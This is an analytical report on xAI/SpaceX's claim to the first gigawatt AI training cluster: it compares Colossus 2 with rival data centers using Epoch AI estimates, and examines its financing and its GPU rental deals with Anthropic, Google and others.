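When Musk announced the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" on January 17, 2026, the largest AI data center was probably outside Memphis. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 626 MW of IT power running, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, while Colossus 2 had 239 MW. Neither site had a gigawatt, even with cooling and losses included. Musk's claim was premature, although satellite estimates show no rival with a gigawatt at a single site either.

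SpaceX's later wording, "the first company to deploy a coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", is harder to disprove. It gives no date, so it only had to be true by the time SpaceX filed its registration statement in May and June. "Gigawatt-scale" covers anything designed for about a gigawatt. The claim is about the company rather than one site, so SpaceX can count Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together. Outsiders can rarely check whether a rival's cluster is "coherent".

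### The rival sites

Amazon built New Carlisle for Anthropic under Project Rainier. The campus became "fully operational" in October 2025, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025), but only seven of its 30 planned buildings were running then, with about 400 MW of IT power. Amazon also claimed that it was the world's largest data center at the time and said all its power was reserved for training Anthropic's Claude models. Both statements come from a copied news article, Neon Vagabond's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*.

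Epoch AI estimates that 16 buildings with 910 MW of IT power were running by March 23, 2026. Adding the 20 percent overhead that Epoch usually assumes for Amazon brings the whole facility to about 1,090 MW. Amazon plans for all 30 buildings to draw 2.2 GW, or about 73 MW each. At that rate, 16 buildings would draw about 1.17 GW, while the 11 running in January would have drawn only 0.8 GW. The site has more than a million Trainium2 chips, which Amazon designs itself.

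OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, uses about 400,000 Nvidia GPUs of the same generation as those in Colossus 2. Crusoe announced in September 2025 that the first phase was live, and Oracle, which owns the chips, said in April 2026 that 200 MW was operational. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists 824 MW of IT power from November 1, 2026, when Epoch expected all eight buildings to be running. That implies 990 to 1,150 MW for the whole facility, depending on overhead.

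**Microsoft** has two large sites called Fairwater, which Epoch AI believes it shares with OpenAI. The one near Atlanta has 636 MW of IT power. The Wisconsin site has 369 MW and started in April 2026, when chief executive Satya Nadella announced that it was operational. Neither reaches a gigawatt alone, but together they have 1,005 MW. Epoch AI's dataset lists Wisconsin under a project called "Microsoft AI WAN". A WAN, or wide area network, connects distant sites, so Microsoft evidently wants the two Fairwater sites to work together.

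Meta's Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, began as a conventional data center in 2017 and switched to AI in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Its buildings, some of which belong to other data center companies, stretch over about eight kilometers and include several large tents. Epoch AI estimates its IT power at 676 MW and its total facility power at 810 to 950 MW, all for Meta's own use. Meta says another site, Hyperion in Louisiana, will eventually have 5 GW, but Epoch AI has found no concrete evidence of that much at the location now under construction.

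**Google** spreads its AI chips, called TPUs, over many medium-sized campuses. Ontiveros and colleagues left it out of their 2025 ranking because of its skill at training across them. In January 2026, its three sites around Columbus, Ohio, had the equivalent of about 437,000 H100s, and all eleven Google sites that Epoch AI tracked had about 940,000. Each H100-equivalent at Google's Omaha site uses about 1.8 kilowatts, according to Globaia's September copy of Epoch AI's dataset. At that rate, the Ohio sites would have had roughly 0.9 GW with cooling, and all eleven about 2 GW. Both figures would be lower if the other sites had newer TPUs than Omaha.

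A Chinese site also has a later claim to a gigawatt. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the AI developer Z.ai had finished a 1 GW data center using only Chinese chips, but had switched on only part of it.

### A forecast that was too early for every site

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five American sites would reach a gigawatt of facility power. The table compares those dates with Epoch AI's later estimates.

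| Site | Forecast | Reached a gigawatt of facility power |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | About March 23, 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Second half of May 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, then listed as Microsoft Fayetteville | March 2026, borderline | Not yet |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | Not yet |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | About November 1, 2026, borderline |

All five sites were at least two months late, but New Carlisle and Colossus 2 came first and second. Epoch AI forecast computing capacity more accurately. It expected Colossus 2 to have the most of any site in 2026, at 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and its latest estimate is 1.475 million.

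Epoch AI also revises its estimates for past months. It lists Prometheus as the world's largest AI data center by computing capacity from late February 2026 and again from late May, but by September it had lowered its estimates for those months so much that Prometheus would never have held the record. In early November Prometheus was not among the five largest sites, but it has since returned to fourth place.

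Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* noted that Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to reach a gigawatt first, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

### First by which measure?

The table shows when each site met the main criteria. The dates for New Carlisle and Abilene are less certain than they look, because Epoch AI estimated them from how long earlier buildings took rather than from direct evidence that the new ones were running.

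| Site | Announced as a running gigawatt | Facility power | IT power | Campuses | One coherent cluster | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | January 2026 | Late May 2026 | By late September 2026, if Musk's GPU count is right | One | SpaceX says so | xAI's training, plus rentals |
| New Carlisle | No | Late March 2026 | Mid-October 2026 | One | Unknown | Anthropic, reportedly for training |
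| Abilene | No | Early November 2026 | Not yet | One | Unknown | OpenAI, split unknown |
| Fairwater, both sites | No | Around mid-2026, combined | Around mid-2026 or later, combined | Two | Unknown | OpenAI and Microsoft, split unknown |
| Prometheus | No | Not yet | Not yet | One | Unknown | Meta, split unknown |
| Google's Ohio sites | No | Possibly before 2026 | Unknown | Three | Unknown | Google, split unknown |

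Colossus 2 was first only by announcement and, probably, by IT power.

By facility power, New Carlisle was probably first, about two months ahead of Colossus 2, but that lead is smaller than the likely error. For record-setting sites, Epoch AI expects its dates to be within three months of the true ones about 80 percent of the time. If SpaceX can count Colossus 1 as well, the estimated gap shrinks to about two weeks, because the two Memphis sites together had about 1,080 MW of facility power by April 6.

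Colossus 2 appears to have reached a gigawatt of IT power first, although Epoch AI's records show the opposite order. They show New Carlisle passing a gigawatt on October 19 and Colossus 2 at 946 MW in early November, but Epoch AI had not yet updated its estimate for Colossus 2. On September 24, Musk said the site had 550,000 GPUs, which need between 1.07 and 1.23 GW. If those GPUs were running, as one report of his posts said, Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt at least 25 days before New Carlisle.

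If several campuses can be counted together, Colossus 2 was probably not the first. Anthropic also uses another Amazon campus, the Madison Mega Site, which had about 210,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. If its chips need as much power as those at New Carlisle, the two campuses together had about 900 MW of IT power by December 23, or almost 1.1 GW with overhead. That was more than three weeks before Musk's post. Google may have passed a gigawatt across its campuses even earlier.

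Coherence is the most important criterion for SpaceX's claim, but there is not enough public evidence to settle it. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other, usually within 10 kilometers, and share an owner or operator, whether or not a network joins them. By that rule of thumb, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 are separate data centers. Amazon has not shown that all 16 buildings at New Carlisle could work on one training run in March, and SpaceX has not shown the same for its own sites. Amazon was probably ahead of SpaceX if New Carlisle was coherent by then, but otherwise SpaceX may well be right.

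The companies also do not publish how they divide their computing between training and inference. The most specific statement is that Amazon reserved New Carlisle's power for training Claude. Even if that is true, Anthropic can use the same chips to answer customers' questions.

Average consumption of a gigawatt would be a stricter test than any of these. Epoch AI estimates that sites average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so a site needs about 1.25 to 1.7 GW of facility power to pass. New Carlisle, with about 1.24 GW, probably falls just short. Colossus 2 has about 1.6 GW by the newest estimate and may have passed in the autumn, if it had enough electricity.

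### The ranking at the end of 2026

Colossus 2 is now the largest known AI data center by both power and computing capacity.

| Data center | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |

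Colossus 2's lead by power is recent. On November 6, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still ranked New Carlisle first. The extra 300 MW added to Colossus 2's estimate in the following few weeks was capacity Epoch AI had not yet counted, not new construction. At Epoch AI's usual conversion rate, the new estimate implies about 580,000 GPUs, slightly more than Musk counted in September but far fewer than the 770,000 he expected around October 1.

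Colossus 2's 20 percent lead in power is well within Epoch AI's usual margin of error, but it is probably real because SpaceX's nameplate figure for September 30 leaves about 1.38 GW for the site's GPUs, including any that were not running. Its lead in computing capacity is more certain, at about 45 percent over Abilene.

Epoch AI expects no data center to have meaningfully more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The sites most likely to overtake it are one in Goodnight, Texas, which Epoch tentatively attributes to Google; a QTS campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa; and Meta's Hyperion.

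Colossus 2 ranks fifth by planned IT power. Microsoft's Wisconsin site leads with 2,263 MW, due in 2028, followed by New Carlisle with 1,925 MW. Epoch AI projects 1,531 MW for Colossus 2, but that figure covers only three buildings. If xAI installs and powers all 1.21 million GPUs that Musk has planned, they will need about 2,700 MW, more than any other site on the list.

### Why more power does not always mean more computing

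A site's computing capacity is its IT power multiplied by its computing per megawatt, which depends mainly on the chips. In early November, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first by power, with 1,037 MW against 946 MW, but Colossus 2 first by computing capacity, with 1.11 million H100-equivalents against 818,000. The rankings differed because New Carlisle's Trainium2 chips do much less work per watt than Colossus 2's Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. At New Carlisle's computing per megawatt, matching Colossus 2's current capacity would take almost 1.9 GW.

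The difference is even larger for Chinese chips. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 170 MW of IT power, 18 percent of what Epoch AI then estimated for Colossus 2, but only 7 percent of the computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Google's newest TPUs are more efficient than Nvidia's chips, providing almost 1,400 H100-equivalents per megawatt at Lake Mariner, a site that Anthropic uses.

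These comparisons use the chips' maximum speed with 8-bit numbers. Real training runs reach only part of that speed, and the share depends on memory, the network and the software. A site with a slightly lower maximum could therefore train a model faster.

### What being first is worth

A large single site lets a developer use more chips for one model without relying on slow links between cities. Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that the largest training run could need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents by late 2027 if training runs keep growing as they have. No site is that big yet, so a company that already has the largest one and has learned to run it has a head start.

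But the lead matters less if others catch up quickly. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled about every seven months since 2024. At that pace, a two-month lead equals about 22 percent growth in the record. On Epoch AI's original list, the record changed hands six times between June 2025 and May 2026, and Colossus 2 never held it in that period.

Developers can also split work across sites. Epoch AI notes that companies have already trained models across several campuses, though not yet at the largest scale. Separate data centers can also handle inference and the part of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts problems, because neither requires exchanging data at every step. For these uses, the total computing capacity a company owns or rents matters more than the size of its largest site. Colossus 2's 1.475 million H100-equivalents equal only about 7 percent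 of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

Concentrating so much capacity in one place also makes a company vulnerable to local problems. In early 2026, a court order against the Southaven turbines could have stopped all of Colossus 2, while Google could lose any one of its campuses and keep most of its capacity.

xAI had little time to use the full gigawatt by itself. Colossus 2 passed a gigawatt of facility power in late May, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of the site from June.

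## Who paid for it

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had cost about $35.8 billion, including chips, by mid-June 2026. That is eleven times the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's AI segment, which includes Grok and X. Private investors and lenders must have supplied most of the money, because about 440,000 GPUs were probably already in place when SpaceX's share sale closed on June 15.

### The $20 billion round

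xAI had aimed to raise $15 billion in its Series E, the funding round it announced on January 6, 2026, and raised $20 billion. xAI named six financial investors: Valor Equity Partners, StepStone Group, Fidelity, the Qatar Investment Authority, MGX and Baron Capital. Nvidia and Cisco took part as "strategic investors", meaning companies with a business interest in xAI as well as a financial one. xAI said it would spend the money on infrastructure, AI products and research, but gave no amounts and did not mention any particular share for Colossus 2.

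Some of the $20 billion was probably debt. In October, Bloomberg's *xAI to Raise $20 Billion After Nvidia and Others Boost Round* (2025) reported that the total included equity and debt in a separate company that would buy Nvidia processors and rent them to xAI for Colossus 2. The plan was for about $7.5 billion of equity and up to $12.5 billion of debt, according to the Bloomberg story that The Edge Singapore republished. If the plan held, more than half of the money was borrowed against the processors. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) noted that xAI did not give the final split in January.

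xAI did not publish a valuation either. In September Bloomberg's *Musk’s XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (2025) cited a person familiar with the deal. By November CNBC was reporting $230 billion for the next round, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI closes 20 billion dollar funding round* thought the final figure was probably higher still. At $230 billion, investors were paying about 72 times the AI segment's revenue for 2025.

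### Chips bought by a fund and leased to xAI

xAI wanted to own most of its data centers, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, which relied mainly on cloud companies. It could not pay for them alone, so it turned to Valor, a longtime backer of Musk, according to *Musk’s xAI pursuing $20 billion Nvidia chips lease deal* (2025), which summarizes reporting by The Information. The arrangement works roughly like this:

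1. Valor sets up a company whose only business is to own chips, and investors put equity into it.
2. The company borrows the rest of the money and pledges the chips as security.
3. It buys GPUs from Nvidia and leases them to xAI for five years.
4. xAI's rent repays the lenders and then gives the investors their return.

The Information described the deal as lease-to-own, so xAI would keep the chips at the end. Verdict reports that the debt is secured only by the GPUs, not by xAI's other assets. If xAI stopped paying, the lenders could take the GPUs and rent or sell them to someone else. They would then depend on used GPUs holding their value, which is risky when new generations are much faster.

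In one such deal, Valor's fund agreed to buy $5.4 billion of equipment, including GB200s, and lease it to an xAI subsidiary, with $3.5 billion coming from financing led by the investment firm Apollo (tED magazine's *Apollo Backs $5.4B Valor and xAI Data Center Transaction* reprints Apollo's statement). The contract is a "triple net lease", so the subsidiary pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance as well as rent. Epoch AI's cost for the first cluster comes to about $83,000 per GPU, including the building. At that price, $5.4 billion would cover about 65,000 GPUs, and more if the building is excluded. If all of them went to Colossus 2, Valor's fund owned more than half of the first cluster there.

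Nvidia sells the chips in these deals and also helps finance them. It planned to invest up to $2 billion in xAI's round and is the anchor investor in Valor's fund, though the two investments may be partly the same money. Critics call such deals circular, because a supplier that funds its customers can make demand for its products look stronger than it is. The effect was limited in the $5.4 billion purchase, because Apollo's financing left $1.9 billion for Nvidia and the fund's other investors to provide. Nvidia therefore cannot have paid for more than about a third of the equipment. The deals are also risky for Nvidia because, if xAI failed, it would lose its investment and a large customer just as many used GPUs came onto the market.

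Some of this debt is on the company's books despite the leasing. In its second draft registration statement, dated May 7, 2026, SpaceX listed $9.1 billion of "other financings", including AI equipment in "failed sale-leaseback transactions". In a sale-leaseback, a company sells equipment and rents it back. If the seller keeps too much control over the equipment, for instance because it can buy it back, the sale fails for accounting purposes and accountants treat the deal as a loan.

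These loans seem to have been expensive. SpaceX (2026) reported $513 million of interest to related parties in the first half of the year, including $186 million in the first quarter. It does not name these parties in its results, though a lender with close ties to Musk, such as Valor, would fit. The first quarter's interest works out to about 8 percent a year if they held the whole $9.1 billion, and more if they held less.

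### What SpaceX brought

When SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, it took on the chip spending. Starlink, SpaceX's profitable satellite business, hardly funded Colossus 2, although The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* calls Starlink the cash machine that funds everything else.

Subtracting each segment's capital spending from its adjusted EBITDA (its operating result before depreciation, share-based pay and a few unusual items) gives a rough measure of what it had left over. In 2025 Starlink's segment had $3.0 billion left over. The rocket business was $3.2 billion short, which used up all of that, and the AI segment was $14.0 billion short. In the first half of 2026 the rockets and satellites together were $0.8 billion short, and AI was $23.0 billion short. These figures leave out interest, taxes and customers' advance payments, but the gap is far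 too large for those to matter much.

SpaceX mainly contributed its ability to borrow and to sell shares. By the end of April it owed $20 billion on a bridge loan, a temporary loan that a company expects to replace with longer-term funding. It needed that funding soon, because its cash had fallen from $24.7 billion at the end of December to $15.9 billion at the end of March, and it spent $18.4 billion on buildings and equipment in the second quarter.

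The share sale solved the problem. In the June 3 version of its registration statement, SpaceX offered 555.6 million shares at an expected $135 each and gave the underwriters the right to buy 83.3 million more. It sold all of them and received about $85.7 billion after expenses. It ended June with $100 billion in cash and securities. SpaceX had told investors that it would spend the proceeds on AI computing, rockets and satellites, but not how much would go to each.

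On June 26 SpaceX also completed a $25 billion bond sale. SpaceX (2026) said it would use the money to repay the bridge loan in full, which left about $5 billion for other purposes. The bonds mature between 2031 and 2056 and pay an average of 5.855 percent, or almost $1.5 billion a year. They are unsecured, so the bondholders rely on SpaceX as a whole to pay them and have no claim on particular chips. In 2025, by contrast, Valor's lenders had a claim on the chips but not on the rest of xAI.

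New shareholders have little say in how SpaceX spends their money. SpaceX expected Musk to have about 82.4 percent of the votes after the sale, enough to outvote all other shareholders on any matter, including the size of the AI budget.

### Spending and losses

SpaceX restated its accounts as if it had always owned xAI and X, so figures from before and after the merger are comparable. The table shows the AI segment's results in billions of dollars.

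| Period | Revenue | Operating result | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.2 | −6.4 | 12.7 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8 | −2.5 | 7.7 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.6 | −1.3 | 15.8 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 7.6 | Probably a profit | Part of SpaceX's 19.6 |

SpaceX spreads the cost of new chips over their useful life as depreciation, so the losses do not include the full price in the quarter it buys them. In the second quarter the AI segment had an adjusted EBITDA of $1.1 billion, which SpaceX presented as progress. Subtracting depreciation of $1.9 billion and share-based pay of $0.5 billion gives the operating loss of $1.3 billion. Depreciation will keep rising as the equipment from 2026 goes into service.

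*SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports a third-quarter operating profit of $2.79 billion for SpaceX as a whole, of which Starlink's segment earned $2.37 billion. The other $0.42 billion came from rockets and AI together. If the rocket business lost money again, as it did in each of the first two quarters, the AI segment earned more than $0.42 billion.

The jump in revenue came partly from rent paid by Anthropic and Google, and partly from SpaceX's acquisition of Cursor, a maker of AI coding software. SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and the deal was due to close in the same quarter.

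SpaceX's net income of $4.4 billion was higher than its operating profit, so at least $1.6 billion came from outside its business operations. Operating profit is therefore the better guide to how the AI spending is going.

### What the site cost

Epoch AI's $35.8 billion for 946 MW of IT power works out to about $38 million per megawatt. Its estimates for other dates give practically the same rate:

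| Date | IT power | Estimated cost | Cost per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion | $38.1 million |
| April 2026 | 490 MW | $18.6 billion | $38.0 million |
| June 2026 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion | $37.8 million |
| February 2027 (projected) | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion | $37.9 million |

Because the rate is so steady, Epoch AI probably multiplies the power by a typical cost rather than using xAI's actual bills. If xAI got a discount on its chips or constructed its buildings cheaply, the estimate would not reflect the savings.

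Judging by SpaceX's accounts, Epoch AI's total is about right or somewhat too high. From July 2025 to June 2026 the AI segment spent $33.0 billion on buildings and equipment, while SpaceX's nameplate capacity grew from 0.4 to 1.4 GW. That is about $33 million per megawatt. The nameplate probably resembles server power more than IT power, so the comparable Epoch AI figure is $43 million. SpaceX's rate is about a quarter lower, even though its spending includes unfinished buildings and perhaps chips that had not arrived. Some leased chips may be missing from its capital spending, and adding Valor's $5.4 billion would raise the rate to $38 million. The nameplate figures are rounded, so the growth could have been between 0.9 and 1.1 GW.

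The much lower figure of $2.7 million per megawatt comes from the first confidential draft of the registration statement, dated March 30, 2026. SpaceX described it as the "data center construction costs" of the site's first two clusters and compared it with an industry benchmark of $12.3 million. By the May 7 draft, SpaceX had replaced both numbers with the statement that its costs were "considerably lower than industry benchmarks", and it has not explained why.

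Construction costs normally cover the building, its electrical equipment and its cooling, but not the computers. The figure of $2.7 million per megawatt can't include the chips. At the site's average of 1.95 kilowatts per GPU, a megawatt runs about 513 GPUs, so $2.7 million would be only about $5,300 per GPU. Epoch AI's estimate is more than 15 times as much. The two figures cover different purchases, so xAI could have spent $2.7 million per megawatt on construction and more than $30 million per megawatt on everything else.

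Even as a construction cost, the figure probably makes xAI look more economical than it was. The company started with an existing warehouse, and it rents turbines that another builder might have to buy. SpaceX did not say whether the figure included the batteries, the power lines from Mississippi or the purchase of the warehouse.

In its March 30 draft, SpaceX put the computing power of both Memphis sites at 0.7 GW, immediately after calling xAI the first company with a gigawatt-scale cluster. In the May draft it put their nameplate power on March 31 at approximately 1.0 GW. It cannot have added 0.3 GW in a day, so the 0.7 GW either dated from the end of December, like several other figures in the March draft, or covered only GPUs that were running. Subtracting about 320 MW for Colossus 1 from the 0.7 GW leaves roughly 380 MW for Colossus 2. Either way, Colossus 2 could not have had the gigawatt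 Musk claimed on January 17.

### Payback in under a month?

In an analysis that Morningstar published, the research firm PitchBook combined the deleted figure with Anthropic's rent of $1.25 billion a month and concluded that SpaceX could recoup its AI infrastructure spending in under a month. The calculation seems to be 430 MW × $2.7 million, or $1.16 billion, divided by the monthly rent. PitchBook added that payback would take 2.2 months at double the cost. That implies 1.1 months at the original cost, which does not quite match its first estimate.

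The larger problem is that PitchBook left out the cost of the GPUs, even though Anthropic pays for working GPUs. PitchBook also compared different machines, since the $1.16 billion is for 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, while the rent is for 325,000 GPUs, most of them at Colossus 1.

A fairer calculation compares the full cost of the first two clusters, $18.6 billion, with what their 220,000 GPUs would earn at the prices customers pay. Dividing Anthropic's rent by computing capacity, rather than equally among its 325,000 GPUs, avoids undervaluing the Blackwells, since most of the GPUs are older and slower. Google pays far more per GPU than Anthropic does, at $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs.

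| Method | Cost | Rent per month | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| PitchBook's, without chips | $1.16 billion | $1.25 billion | Under 1 month |
| Anthropic's average price per GPU | $18.6 billion | $0.85 billion | 22 months |
| Anthropic's price by computing capacity | $18.6 billion | $1.35 billion | 14 months |
| Google's price per GPU | $18.6 billion | $1.84 billion | 10 months |

Running costs lengthen these times a little. The two clusters need about 640 MW, including cooling. Electricity would cost $37 million a month at an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour, and interest at the rate on SpaceX's bonds would add about $91 million. The range then becomes roughly 11 to 26 months, not counting staff, repairs or taxes. That would be an excellent return on equipment that lasts five years, provided someone keeps renting it at these prices.

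### Is the spending sound?

In SpaceX's second-quarter commentary, its chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, credited the computing contracts with much of the improvement in margins and promised "attractive returns". PitchBook's analysts called the Anthropic deal the strongest evidence that the AI business had commercial substance. That point holds despite their mistake about payback, because a direct competitor would not pay $15 billion a year for computers it could easily get elsewhere. Fortune calculated in July that the Anthropic and Google contracts could bring in about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's entire revenue in 2025. The optimists' best evidence so far came in the third quarter, when AI revenue was more than $1 billion above what analysts expected.

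Critics point to SpaceX's cash burn. Peers, in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises*, compared the company to a young startup because it burned $16 billion in the second quarter on revenue of $7.8 billion. In the third quarter, capital spending still exceeded revenue by $5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported on August 4 that SpaceX's shares had lost about half their value since peaking at $211 shortly after the share sale, leaving them well below the $135 offer price. They fell more than 7 percent further that evening. Second-quarter spending ran at an annual rate of $73.5 billion, while analysts had expected $48.7 billion.

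The investor newsletter Beyond The Hype argued in *SpaceX Tesla AI Buildout Looking Super Risky* (October 20, 2026) that hopes of a one-year payback were "wishful thinking" because customers can leave on 90 days' notice. It expected Google to leave within weeks or months and Anthropic in 2027, and saw little chance of replacing them. It estimated that Grok needs only a few hundred megawatts to serve its users. The Next Web found that a single buyer, apparently Anthropic, accounted for 19.5 percent of SpaceX's second-quarter revenue, or about $1.5 billion. That was nearly all of the $1.6 billion that the new computing contracts brought in that quarter.

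SpaceX's figures partly support the newsletter. The company valued its computing contracts at $14.1 billion, counting only the period in which neither side can cancel. That is less than 40 percent of Epoch AI's figure for the cost of Colossus 2, and equals about six and a half months of full payments from Anthropic and Google. But 90 days of those payments would total only about $6.5 billion. Unless other customers account for the difference, at least one of the two companies must have committed for longer than the newsletter implies.

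On this evidence, the spending on Colossus 2 up to mid-2026 looks defensible. SpaceX would recover it with one to two years of rent at current prices, and if a customer left early, SpaceX would still have the GPUs. Future spending is harder to justify. Gerut cites forecasts that SpaceX's capital spending will rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197.4 billion in 2028, and that its debt will rise to $350 billion in 2029. Its long-term debt was about $29 billion in March 2026. The chips this money buys will enter a market in which Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta have also added many gigawatts of capacity, and SpaceX has no public contracts that would pay for them.

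## Renting the cluster to other AI companies

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. By December, outside tenants probably had more than half of the site's GPUs.

### The Anthropic agreements

Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced a deal on May 6 that covered only Colossus 1 and would give Anthropic all of that site's capacity within the month. Anthropic soon extended the deal to Colossus 2, according to Verdict's *Anthropic secures SpaceX deal*, which cites a post by Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown.

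According to SpaceX's registration statement, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for about 325,000 GPUs across the two sites, with a lower fee in May and June while capacity ramped up. After the first three months, either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice, so the two were committed for only about six months. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reached its total by adding up three years of payments.

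Musk wrote on X that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's" (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). The exit clause has also helped SpaceX keep the contracts private. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked about filing them publicly, SpaceX replied that it did not have to, partly because a business can't be "substantially dependent" on a deal that either side can end so easily.

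The deal has since grown. In late September Reuters saw documents that put its maximum value at $84.5 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议* (2026). Anthropic's registration statement, published on October 26, put it at $120.5 billion. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which should happen in December. Either company can still leave on 90 days' notice, but cannot give that notice before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under another. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that the earliest exits would be in April and May.

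### The price of a GPU-hour

With 730 hours in an average month, the original price works out as:

$1.25 billion / (325,000 GPUs × 730 hours) = $5.27 per GPU-hour

Anthropic pays this whether or not it keeps the GPUs busy.

The best comparison is Google's contract with SpaceX, which runs to June 2029, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026). The contract price is $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, or $11.46 per GPU-hour, more than twice Anthropic's rate.

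Most of the gap probably comes from the chips, since Google's are probably all Blackwells and most of Anthropic's original ones are older. Per H100-equivalent, Anthropic pays $3.32 an hour and Google pays $4.53, which is still over a third more, perhaps because Google signed later or because a single block of new GPUs is more useful than a mixture.

Both prices are well above what the hardware costs. Epoch AI's cost estimates for Anthropic's mix of GPUs, spread over five years, come to about $1.50 per GPU-hour before electricity and interest. Companies negotiate large leases like these privately, so two contracts with the same landlord are weak evidence of the wider market price.

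### Cursor and the other tenants

The coding-software maker Cursor had access before Anthropic did. Under an agreement of April 19, 2026, Cursor provided staff, data, software and technical knowledge instead of cash in exchange for its GPUs. SpaceX wanted to use these to improve Grok. The two companies would jointly own any model they developed together.

SpaceX also got an option to buy Cursor with SpaceX shares. If it didn't buy Cursor, it would owe the company $10 billion in fees, mostly as deferred payment for Cursor's services. SpaceX completed the purchase in August. On the day it announced the completion, Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. Cursor's GPU use now counts as SpaceX's own, though neither company has disclosed how many GPUs Cursor uses.

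Reflection AI, another AI developer, agreed in June to pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029, or up to $6.3 billion (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). That would rent about 18,000 GPUs at Google's price, or about 39,000 at Anthropic's original price. SpaceX also discussed a lease with Microsoft over the summer, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*, but neither company has announced one.

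Musk says Google wants to rent more computing capacity, although its contract lets it leave on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). Musk has an obvious interest in saying so, but his claim conflicts with the prediction in *Beyond The Hype* that Google would leave within months.

### How much of Colossus 2 is left for Grok

If Colossus 1 accounts for 230,000 of Anthropic's original 325,000 GPUs, the other 95,000 are at Colossus 2. Anthropic's count of "over 220,000" for Colossus 1 could leave as many as 105,000 at Colossus 2, which is close to one of Musk's blocks of 110,000.

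In June, Anthropic was renting almost half of the GPUs at the two sites but only about 37 percent of the computing capacity, because xAI had kept most of the Blackwells. At Colossus 2 alone, Anthropic had 22 percent, and xAI and Cursor shared the rest.

The division in December is much less certain, because no public document gives the number of GPUs in the enlarged Anthropic deal. But Anthropic's monthly bill is rising by $1.85 billion, enough to rent about 221,000 GPUs at Google's price, which is almost exactly two blocks. The match could be a coincidence, but it would be expected if SpaceX rents out whole blocks at a standard price.

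The table uses Musk's forecast of 770,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 around October 1. It assumes that all the new rentals are there, since Colossus 1 is full.

| Date and assumption | Anthropic | Google and Reflection | Left for xAI and Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026, 440,000 GPUs | 95,000 | None | 345,000 (78%) |
| December 2026, new GPUs at Google's price | 315,000 | 130,000 | 325,000 (42%) |
| December 2026, new GPUs at Anthropic's original price | 575,000 | 150,000 | 45,000 (6%) |

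The last row is close to a worst case for Grok. SpaceX probably charged more than Anthropic's original price for new chips, because that price was an average that included many old ones. The 42 percent estimate is more plausible. If the November batch of 220,000 GPUs has also arrived and has power, xAI's share would be about 55 percent. The estimate would also change if part of the higher bill comes from a price increase on GPUs that Anthropic was already renting.

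On the middle estimate, xAI has about as many GPUs for its own use at Colossus 2 as it did in June. Tenants have received slightly more GPUs than the cluster has added since then.

In 2025, both sites were mainly used to train Grok. That changed at Colossus 1 when Anthropic moved in and said it would use the new capacity to serve Claude subscribers, which is inference. Colossus 2 was probably still used mainly to train Grok over the summer, when SpaceX was training Grok 5 there. By December, Anthropic may have had as many GPUs at Colossus 2 as xAI. xAI probably has about a third of the GPUs across the two sites, and it has not disclosed how it divides them between training Grok and running it.

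### Why SpaceX rents to its rivals

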